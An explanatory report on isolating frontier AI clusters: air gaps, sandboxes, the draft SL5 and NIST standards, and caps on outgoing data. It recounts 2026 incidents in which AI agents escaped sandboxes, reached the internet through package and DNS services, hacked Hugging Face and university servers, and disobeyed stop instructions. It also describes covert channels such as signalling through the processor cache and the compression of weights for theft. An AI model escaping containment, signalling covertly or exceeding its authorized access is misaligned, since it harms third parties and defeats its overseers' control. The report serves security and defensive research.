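# Air-Gapped and Emission-Shielded Computing for High-Risk AI Development

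## What isolation is meant to stop

Air-gapped computers have no physical or wireless connection to outside networks, so data crosses only when a person deliberately moves it. Emission shielding adds walls, filters and enclosures to prevent anyone from learning something from a machine's stray radio waves, power fluctuations and sounds. Governments have long relied on both for classified work. Whether AI developers need similar protection for their most capable models depends on what they want to stop.

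### What a cluster holds and how data moves

A frontier AI cluster is the large group of linked processors on which a developer trains or runs its most capable models. Its most valuable contents are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, singles out the weights partly because they condense everything a developer spent on data, computing power and research. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A stolen copy is also cheap to run. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief also escapes the monitoring and usage limits that the developer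 imposes on customers.

The same machines hold source code, experimental results and training data. Much of the value of the code and results lies in the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. Because of such insights, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insight can fit into a few sentences, and it usually also exists in documents, on laptops and in researchers' heads, so isolating computers protects weights better than it protects insights. Developers often collect training data from public sources, so its secrecy matters less than whether someone has tampered with it.

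An ordinary cluster regularly exchanges data with the outside. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Most outside traffic passes through the access zone, where a gateway receives users' requests and returns the model's answers, and dedicated machines transfer datasets in and out. Some systems also fetch outside documents while composing an answer. In the management zone, administrators can remotely restart servers or change their low-level software through a small controller on each machine. Some companies also connect several data centers by long-distance fiber to train one model across them.

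Weights can also sit outside the cluster. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected that practice to fade.

### Three purposes

The oldest purpose of isolation is to stop people from stealing or sabotaging what the cluster holds. If the cluster has an outside connection, a foreign intelligence service that bribes an engineer or obtains the engineer's password could copy weight files to a server abroad. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours. Without a connection, somebody has to carry a storage device out of the building, past guards and colleagues. Prevention matters because a stolen copy can't be recalled. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.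 Isolation also helps prevent outsiders from slipping corrupted data or code into the cluster, because everything that enters must pass through a checkpoint.

A second purpose of isolation is to contain the model itself. A model allowed to write and run its own experiments might use its network access to copy its weights elsewhere or break into another company's computers. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic did reach outside systems in 2026. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among a data center's insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Unlike a person, a model cannot carry a disk out of the building, but it can run in many copies, at machine speed, with legitimate access to the processors at every hour. Locks and guards do little to stop this, except when a model persuades a person to help. Containment depends mostly on which connections lead out and how much data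 they can carry.

Isolation can also help an inspector verify how an operator uses AI chips. For example, two governments might agree not to train models above a certain size and to admit each other's inspectors to declared data centers. Examining the declared machines tells an inspector little if a hidden cable could link them to a second hall. If the inspector can confirm that the site has only a few connections, watching those is enough. Guo and Tomlinson touch on this aim when they recommend "verification-by-design", meaning continuous monitoring whose results would build trust among users, operators and exporters, but they don't describe an inspection procedure.

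A measure that serves one purpose can work against another. Anti-theft rules are meant to keep outsiders with instruments out of the room where an inspector works. Shielding that stops a spy from picking up signals also hides them from an inspector who might have wanted to record them from outside. A defender can tolerate more leakage when preventing theft than when containing a model. If a channel is too slow to carry terabytes of weights, the weights are fairly well protected, but a model may still be able to use it to send a short instruction to an accomplice.

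### Side channels and covert channels

Information can still leave a computer that has no network connection, because the computer affects its surroundings. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of computation that can reveal information to an observer. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone or something inside a system deliberately uses to send data.

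The power line into a building can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. Processors draw more current when they work harder, so a spy who measures the line may be able to infer what kind of work they are doing. This leak is a side channel because nobody inside has cooperated. The line becomes a covert channel if a malicious program inside sends a message by making the processors alternate between heavy work for a one and rest for a zero. The spy reads the message by taking the same measurement.

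A defender against a side channel has to weaken an accidental signal, while a defender against a covert channel faces a sender who can repeat the message, slow it down or switch to another physical effect. The channel's speed determines what is at risk. At a hypothetical rate of one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, a 256-bit encryption key a little over four minutes, and a thousand characters of plain text a little over two hours. The size of the weights protects them against slow channels, but keys and research ideas are small enough to leak through them.

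Side-channel attacks were among the methods that the experts RAND consulted disagreed about most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures such as emission shielding were necessary or worth their cost, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states. Some of this disagreement probably reflects what each group has seen, since states seldom publish their methods.

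### RAND's five security levels

How much isolation a developer needs depends on the attacker. Most discussion uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024, which defines five classes of attacker and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. The figures below come from the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Level | Assumed attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
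|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
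| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an exception within SL3, since they have far less money and skill than a syndicate but much better access. At the two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading states can each run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year. SL5 covers only the few operations they rank highest, which use access and infrastructure built up over decades.

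A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, whereas for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of them. The more cautious definition of SL5 seems right, because no developer can hire a thousand specialists for several years to test the claim. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a review of published attacks. The experts largely agreed on what the three lower classes of attacker can do, but agreed much less on the upper two. RAND also warned that it may have underestimated the top attackers, because many of their operations never become public and a state that already owns the necessary tools pays far less for one more attack than the tools cost to develop.

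Physical isolation becomes a major requirement at SL4, where RAND calls for isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and protection against the simplest attacks that exploit emissions. RAND also considers attacks that get past an air gap. Its list of 38 methods for stealing weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks, as well as bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins.

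RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Every attacker class on its scale consists of people, so the scale does not cover a model that acts on its own. An inspector also cannot tell from a rating what the chips are doing.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is turning the top level into requirements. It began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Its first result, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in May. The listed contributors include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though according to the draft, being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in it.

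The draft is written as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. It deliberately covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings and procuring hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and then put it in place within six months. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated description of the project, the SL5 Task Force's staff judge that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI systems can automate AI research. Their mission is to promote SL5, but their judgment is plausible given the 2024 definition.

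Thiergart and colleagues start from RAND's top attacker, with the same thousand people and billion dollars, and widen the list of things to protect. Besides the weights of designated models, the list includes research and software that would help a rival build something comparable, model inputs (which an attacker could poison), and model outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). They want to preserve the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their secrecy, so their threat model includes sabotage.

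Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to fully automating its own AI research. In 2024, RAND had assumed that frontier models must stay online for paying customers, which it saw as a serious constraint on isolating them. But a company that gains most from a model by using it for internal research can do without the customer connection, at least for that model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a network with no external connections.

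The draft is weaker on containment. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They state that version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI and that later versions will likely address the problem more directly. Until then, they rely on a substantial overlap with defenses against states. The overlap is clear for outgoing connections, since removing a cable prevents both spies and models from sending data through it. It is much smaller for the draft's elaborate staff vetting and visitor escort rules, because the model is already inside and the company wants it to run experiments there. The draft's stated objectives do not include the third purpose, verification by outside inspectors.

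### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST Special Publication 800-239, a government document by Guo and Tomlinson, now covers part of the same subject. It compares AI data centers with the older supercomputers for which NIST has already written security guidance, lists the threats that are new or worse, and makes basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. Private companies are not required to follow them. NIST's information technology laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced the document jointly. NIST released it as an initial public draft in July 2026, with comments open from July 27 to September 25.

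The paper covers the computing environment, by which Guo and Tomlinson mean access, management, computation and data storage. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a related initiative, though they do describe supply-chain attacks and insiders as threats. Most of the physical side of isolation, including shielded rooms and guarded entrances, is therefore outside the paper's scope. They mention air gaps only in passing, as something data centers sometimes need in order to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. They add that operators of some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

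## Air gaps, sandboxes and offline training

NIST's glossary defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". A logical connection is any way for data to get from one system to the other. In the usual example, which TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* also gives, someone copies files to a USB drive and carries it to the other machine.

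An arrangement has to meet both conditions. Wi-Fi arguably passes the physical test because it needs no cable, but it fails the other because it moves data without anyone handling it. A tape robot that serves two networks fails for the same reason, since it carries tapes between them on a schedule even though no cable joins them.

The definition describes an air gap as a relation between two systems. People who call a cluster air-gapped usually mean that a gap separates it from every outside network, but they may not have checked every one. The definition also sets no limit on how much data a person may carry across, doesn't require anyone to inspect that data, and doesn't cover stray signals that pass through walls and power lines. A system can therefore meet the definition even if an operator brings in an unchecked disk every hour, though the gap then provides little protection.

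### Firewalls, sandboxes and stored web pages

AI companies mostly use weaker arrangements, and people sometimes describe these in the same words.

A firewall is a device or program that follows rules to let some network traffic through and block the rest. Even the strictest firewall leaves the network cable connected, so protection depends on someone writing the right rules and on the firewall enforcing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that in 2025 OpenAI began keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved internet access, to stop model weights from leaking. This default removes many unneeded connections, but anyone authorized to approve an exception can restore a connection by changing a setting.

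A sandbox uses software to confine a program. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes OpenAI's version for Linux, which puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container limits which files and processes the program can reach. The virtual machine has its own kernel, the core part of an operating system that handles requests for files, memory and devices. A hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, separates the virtual machine from the physical server. A program that breaks out of the container therefore doesn't yet control the server. Firewalls around the server also restrict its connections.

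In an offline training environment, the developer limits what the model can access. OpenAI saves real web pages, indexes them and lets its models search and browse the copies. The models can practice using the web without contacting a live site, although the stored pages need vetting because an attacker may have planted text in them. Staff may still reach the cluster over a network during training.

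| Arrangement | What separates the model from outside networks | What can still cross automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalled network | Rules applied to traffic on a working connection | Whatever the rules allow, or allow by mistake |
| Sandbox | Software on a machine that may be connected | Traffic to every service the sandbox may contact |
| Offline training environment | Stored or simulated pages in place of live ones | Staff access, monitoring and other support traffic |
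| Air gap | No cable, no radio link and no automated transfer | Nothing by design |

An operator can combine these measures. Sandboxes remain useful inside an air-gapped cluster because they separate AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code) from one another, which the air gap alone doesn't do.

### Borderline cases

A cluster whose only outside connection sends logs to a monitoring service is not air-gapped by NIST's definition, because a cable leads out and log entries cross without anyone handling them. Its operator may still call it air-gapped because nobody can browse the web from it. The connection is a containment risk because the model influences what the system logs. For example, text in an error message from the model's program would be sent outside. Ordinary network connections also return replies, so some data comes in. A data diode, which lets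 data pass in only one direction, would stop the replies, but the outgoing transfer would still be automated.

A cluster is not air-gapped if staff start jobs and read results from laptops in another city, even if the models inside have access only to stored pages. It may be a good offline training environment, but a spy who takes over a laptop can do anything its owner is allowed to do, which may include copying weights. If the same staff worked at terminals inside the building that were wired only to the cluster, the terminals would be part of the isolated system and the cluster would still be air-gapped.

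Two air-gapped sites joined by an encrypted line are harder to classify, because it depends on where one draws the boundary. The line carries data automatically, so there is no gap between the sites, and an intruder who controls one has a path to the other. If the line is a private cable that connects to nothing else, the two sites form one larger system, which can still be air-gapped from the rest of the world. If it runs through a telecom company's equipment, each site has a device plugged into an outside network, and neither is air-gapped any longer. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the traffic, but an attacker can probe the encryption devices, which the operator has to trust.

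### Fewer components to trust

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that an air gap with a narrow interface leaves fewer components to trust than a software sandbox. A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break its protection. For a sandbox, this includes the container software, the kernels, the hypervisor, the processor's isolation features, the firewall, every service that the sandboxed program may contact, and the settings of each. These components contain millions of lines of code, most of it written for ordinary users who weren't trying to break out of a sandbox.

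With an air gap, a flaw in one of these components might let a model take over the whole cluster, but it wouldn't connect the model to the internet. To reach the outside, the model would have to use the interface, which could be as small as a terminal that shows short text answers to a person. The defender has to trust the interface, the people who operate it and the inspection that confirmed no other links exist.

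Each additional service that a sandboxed program may contact gives it another possible way out. Suppose each service has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that leads outside, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 5 percent with five services and about 63 percent with a hundred. Adding layers reduces the risk, because a program that must break out of a container and then out of a virtual machine needs two flaws. But a developer loses much of that benefit by letting the program reach many services through all the layers.

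An air gap adds components of its own, so counting components isn't enough to settle the question. People have to carry data in and out and check it. A spy can bribe them, and a model might persuade them through the text it shows them. The interface also has to stay narrow, which is difficult for a company that wants to run thousands of experiments a day. If the company automates the transfers to save time, it no longer has an air gap. The argument for an air gap is convincing for a model that can attack software faster than people can repair it, but less so for theft, because a bribed employee may be the easiest way in with or without an air gap.

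### The Guillotine proposal

A sandbox designer can also reduce the number of trusted components by changing the hardware. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor for models that might threaten humanity. They assume that such a model will study the hypervisor and the machine beneath it for a way to take control, so they would design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage. The hypervisor and the model run on separate processor cores so that the model can't learn about the hypervisor from shared hardware. All the model's communication with outside devices passes through the hypervisor.

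If these defenses fail, Guillotine has physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft. An electromechanical switch can disconnect the network cables, and a model can't reconnect them even if it controls every program on the server. As a last resort, the operator can flood the data center to destroy the machines.

A Guillotine machine isn't air-gapped in normal use, because the model communicates with the outside through the hypervisor. The operator creates the gap by disconnecting the cables after something has gone wrong. This lets the developer keep using the model for connected work, but somebody has to notice the problem and act in time, and an encryption key can leave over a fast link in a fraction of a second. Guillotine is only a proposal and would need hardware that data centers don't have today.

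### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 tested the weaker arrangements. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in detail the most serious one, which began in May. OpenAI was training and testing research models whose actions ran inside sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, so that agents could install software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, which gave even the offline sandboxes an indirect connection to it.

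On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, an agent had also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't learn how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service by July 8. The agents regained internet access and set up a new message board that same day.

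At this point the agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult test that required them to exploit software flaws. Some that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From July 11 they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between July 13 and July 19 they turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines. An alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, which the next day linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach.

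OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the breach. So the agents were mostly looking for answers to hard tasks, and don't seem to have been seeking freedom for its own sake. An operator therefore can't safely rely on a sandbox just because its models have shown no sign of trying to escape.

Rebuilding Artifactory didn't close the route because the new version had the same connection to the internet, and the agents only needed another flaw. If the sandboxes and the package service had been behind an air gap, with staff carrying in packages by hand, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face even after taking over the service. They could still have used the service as a message board and probably attacked the research cluster, since the service and the cluster would both have been on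 their side of the gap.

OpenAI announced its first response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. It now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and had removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It had also designed its new network controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

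According to Business Standard, OpenAI kept outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Engineers need metrics to see how a run is going, logs to investigate what happened, and authentication to establish who may do what. An operator can provide all of these inside an air-gapped network, but the staff who use them then have to work inside it too, which slows research. A cluster with even one automated link to the outside, such as a logging connection, is not air-gapped.

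### Test environments with a working connection

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The models didn't have to break out to reach outside systems because an ordinary internet connection had been left open. Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, according to a later Anthropic report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

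In other tests, the evaluators had left the connection open on purpose. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers gave it access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 attempts to hack third parties in the UK tests, as well as an incident involving an OpenAI model at the testing firm Irregular. A source told Axios that internet access was meant to make such tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. These cases are weak evidence about how well sandboxes hold, because the internet link was part of the test, but they do show that some of the people involved had a poor understanding of what their models could reach.

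Anthropic's first review missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic was checking after the fact whether its tests had been online. With an air gap, staff can check before a test begins by tracing the cables and looking for radios. That is a big job in a large data center, but an air gap is still easier to confirm than the combined effect of many firewall rules and settings at several companies.

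### The September 20 escape

By September, OpenAI had moved its frontier training into an offline environment of stored pages, and on September 20 a model found a way out. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* summarizes the company's incident report. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the environment's domain name system (DNS) service, which translates website names into network addresses, was passing requests to the outside, and it used this to question a public chatbot.

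The link left open was a misconfigured name-lookup service. Nearly all networked software relies on one, so it is easy to leave running and forget. Models that browse only stored pages rarely need to look up live addresses, and an air-gapped cluster could have answered any remaining lookups from a local list.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behavior in under 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff canceled it by hand about two and a half hours later. The delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent was asking a chatbot for help with a puzzle, but it would have been long enough to copy a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection. Guillotine's cable switch would face the same difficulty, since it wouldn't help much if the response to an alarm took hours.

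OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, limited lookups to approved names and request types, and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused frontier training more broadly. Frontier training restarted on October 1, eleven days after the escape, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

### What OpenAI's red-teaming found

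OpenAI looked for other openings by red-teaming its training environment, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It gave teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest hacking skills, isolated copies of the infrastructure along with source code and configuration details. The agents tried to reach an outside server and cross internal security boundaries, among other goals. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

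The results were worst for the connections that OpenAI had kept. Business Standard quotes the company saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. Huxiu reports that one such route was through a metrics service. This supports the trusted-components argument fairly directly, because OpenAI had already cut the number of outside connections after July and had every reason to secure the rest.

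The agents also escaped from virtual machines by exploiting a series of bugs in the software meant to contain them. The virtual machines were linked to their host by the server they shared. OpenAI reported and fixed flaws in several virtual-machine systems and contributed patches to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

In another test, two agents in separate virtual machines exchanged messages, although they had no network access and no file that both could write to. They were running on the same physical machine and signaled to each other through its processor cache, a small, fast memory that programs on one processor can share. Huxiu notes that in most of these tests the agents had received hints about where to look or how to encode a message. The experiment therefore shows that the channel works, but not how often a model would discover it alone. The agents of May and July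 had found their message board without such help, so unprompted communication is plausible.

An air gap around the cluster would not stop two agents inside it from signaling this way. To prevent that, the operator has to run them on separate machines or use hardware that isolates them from each other, as Guillotine's does for the model and its hypervisor. Agents on separate machines may still be able to signal through physical covert channels such as heat or sound.

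Huxiu reported that some commenters complained OpenAI had given its attackers all the tools, while others thought a test should favor the attacker. The second view is more persuasive for finding weaknesses, since a model in training may have weeks to learn about its surroundings. However, an ordinary training run might not produce the same attacks at the same rate.

OpenAI concluded overall that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out other routes, so protection depended partly on the monitors noticing an escape and on somebody stopping it, and that last step went wrong on September 20. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI said its monitors currently caught every attempt to get around its security, but acknowledged that stronger models might find unknown weaknesses. Nearly all of this evidence comes from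 OpenAI itself, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

### Training without live internet access

Anthropic restricted internet access before OpenAI announced its policy. On October 9, Anthropic published a review of further cases in which Claude had misused access to real websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a scientific tool hosted by a university, then exploited a flaw in the tool to run commands on the server. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. In these cases, Claude used live web access that Anthropic had provided for the task.

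Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, but it extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. The reported restriction covers evaluations, not training, though Anthropic was also reviewing its training environments and removing or fixing those that rewarded models for getting around limits on their tools.

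Two weeks later, on October 23, OpenAI set out its own policy in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It would train frontier models, and run most evaluations, without live internet access. Agents would keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but would use them on stored pages and communicate only with agents they had permission to contact. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't explain what those safeguards would be. The model that escaped on September 20 was already in an offline environment, so the announcement mainly made public an approach that OpenAI had already started and since repaired, and committed the company to it.

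When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, it still trained models without live internet access and used network perimeters to isolate the training cluster, along with sandboxes and monitoring.

### Which of these arrangements was an air gap

None of the arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026 was an air gap. OpenAI's July sandboxes could contact a service with its own internet connection, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests were online. Anthropic's October policy restricts what models may reach during evaluations rather than physically disconnecting the machines.

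OpenAI's training environment since October 1 comes closest to an air gap, because its models have no intended route to the live internet. But OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible for now, since some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Those connections are automated, so the environment doesn't meet NIST's definition, however well OpenAI guards them. By "not feasible", OpenAI seems to mean too disruptive to research, because metrics and logs don't have to leave the building. To air-gap this environment, OpenAI would have to move those services and the staff who rely on them inside, remove the remaining links, and have people carry approved data across by hand.

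## Dividing the network and capping what can leave

An air gap keeps outsiders off an AI company's network, but it doesn't separate the model weights from the people and programs inside. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore also divides the network internally. It puts the weights in small inner networks and limits how fast data can leave those networks.

### The draft network from the outside in

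The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so a company can't serve customers from it. All of its equipment, including staff terminals, sits in Red Zones, which are physically hardened areas where the company may process or store protected information. The rest of a building can be a Black Zone, an area with no network path to that information.

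The SL5 Network can cover several sites, such as remote data centers and an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues call the whole network air-gapped, but it doesn't meet NIST's definition if the links run through a telecom company's equipment.

Most research takes place in this wider network, where researchers can try out code before it has gone through full human review. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of the experiments, and they confine these to physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Lower-risk models can also run in the wider network.

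A Weight Enclave is an innermost isolated network that holds the systems with direct access to the weights of designated models, the ones the company has decided need SL5 protection. Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference (running a trained model to get answers) and research into the models' internal workings all happen there. An enclave blocks all software by default. Developers have to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

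A valid signature shows that the company approved a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe in combination with others. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone who controls the host computer runs approved operations in an order that carries data out. The chip's built-in software could refuse any sequence the company hasn't approved, or developers could merge small operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. It is unclear whether these methods are practical for ordinary training and inference, and whether chips with the necessary features will arrive in time.

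Thiergart and colleagues also describe the enclaves as air-gapped, which is misleading. Requests and answers cross an enclave's boundary automatically, so there is no air gap in NIST's sense between an enclave and the research network around it. Protection depends on limiting how much can pass through the connection. The draft does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

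### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher asks a designated model whether a change to the training method would help small models learn faster. The request goes from a terminal in the wider network into the enclave, where the model plans an experiment and writes the code. The model may write many pages of reasoning, but software inside the enclave can remove them and send out only the code. A confined machine in the wider network then trains two small models, one with the change and one without. The measurements go back into the enclave, and the model sends the researcher a short conclusion.

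The designated model's weights never left the enclave, and nobody had to sign the experiment's code. But if the change works and the researcher wants to try it on the designated model itself, the code has to run next to the weights, so the company has to test and sign it before it enters the enclave. The enclave can combine the results before sending them out to save bandwidth. Researchers who study the model's internal workings would probably be affected most, because nearly all of their experiments need the weights.

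Thiergart and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which the designated model sends out only a high-level plan, and less capable models in the wider network write the code. This saves bandwidth and may help with containment. In the ordinary version, the company guards the model's weights in its strictest area but runs the model's code in a less strict one. A misaligned model could use its experiments to attack the research network, much as OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster in July 2026. It would still have to get past the outer air gap to reach the internet.

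### The cap on outgoing data

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how many bits can leave per second. An intruder who takes over a server can change a limit set in software, but cannot make a link send faster than its electronics allow. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent the theft of weights even if nobody notices the attempt. They add monitoring for unusual traffic and steganography (hiding data inside ordinary-looking output).

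*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that companies limit uploads from their model servers to what customers need. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also recommends that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request. Under this rule, an intruder on the server can't start a transfer without help from outside.

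The protection that a cap gives is easy to calculate. A byte has eight bits, so

time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second.

One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it takes about 22 hours to leave at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Thiergart and colleagues haven't set any thresholds yet, so the rates in this table are only examples.

| Outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed 16-fold | 10 MB of research code |
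|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours | Less than a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 80 seconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 hours |

These times all assume the thief can use the whole link. In practice, legitimate traffic takes up part of it, and a thief who wants to stay hidden has to use even less.

The compressed column matters because a thief doesn't need a copy that runs immediately. Developers compress models two- to fourfold for everyday use. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) about 16-fold, then restored it with a little extra training. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.6 percent. They estimate that compressing weights 16- to 100-fold could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. The 16-fold result comes from a very small model, and the higher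 figures rest partly on how closely compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the restored model. Even so, a company should set its cap by the compressed size of its weights.

A slow leak also gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1 percent, a thief who needed 93 days would finish undetected about 39 percent of the time, but one who needed 5.8 days would do so about 94 percent of the time. A cap of 1 Mbit/s is therefore much weaker if the thief compresses the weights. At 10 kbit/s, even the compressed copy would take more than a year and a half, and under the same assumption the thief would almost certainly be caught.

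### How much an enclave needs to send

A company has to set the cap high enough for the model's useful output, which leaves through the same link that stolen weights would. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each send 50 tokens per second, at roughly four characters per token. Together they produce about 16 Mbit/s of plain text. A link that fast could carry a terabyte of weights in 5.8 days.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. It can reduce the output by keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and sending summaries instead of full results.

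Better compression of the output would also allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite their answers briefly, then encoded the text using a language model. This reduced the answers to 3 to 4 percent of their original size. In the example above, a cap of about half a megabit per second would then be enough, and sending out the terabyte would take roughly six months.

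Rewriting works for explanations but is risky for code, where a small change can break a program. Exact compression saves less space than rewriting. Rinberg and colleagues put the compressed size at around 10 percent of the original for text similar to the encoding model's training data, compared with about a third for common compression software. The enclave would also have to run the compression software, giving the company another program to check and sign.

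### Ideas are small enough to leave

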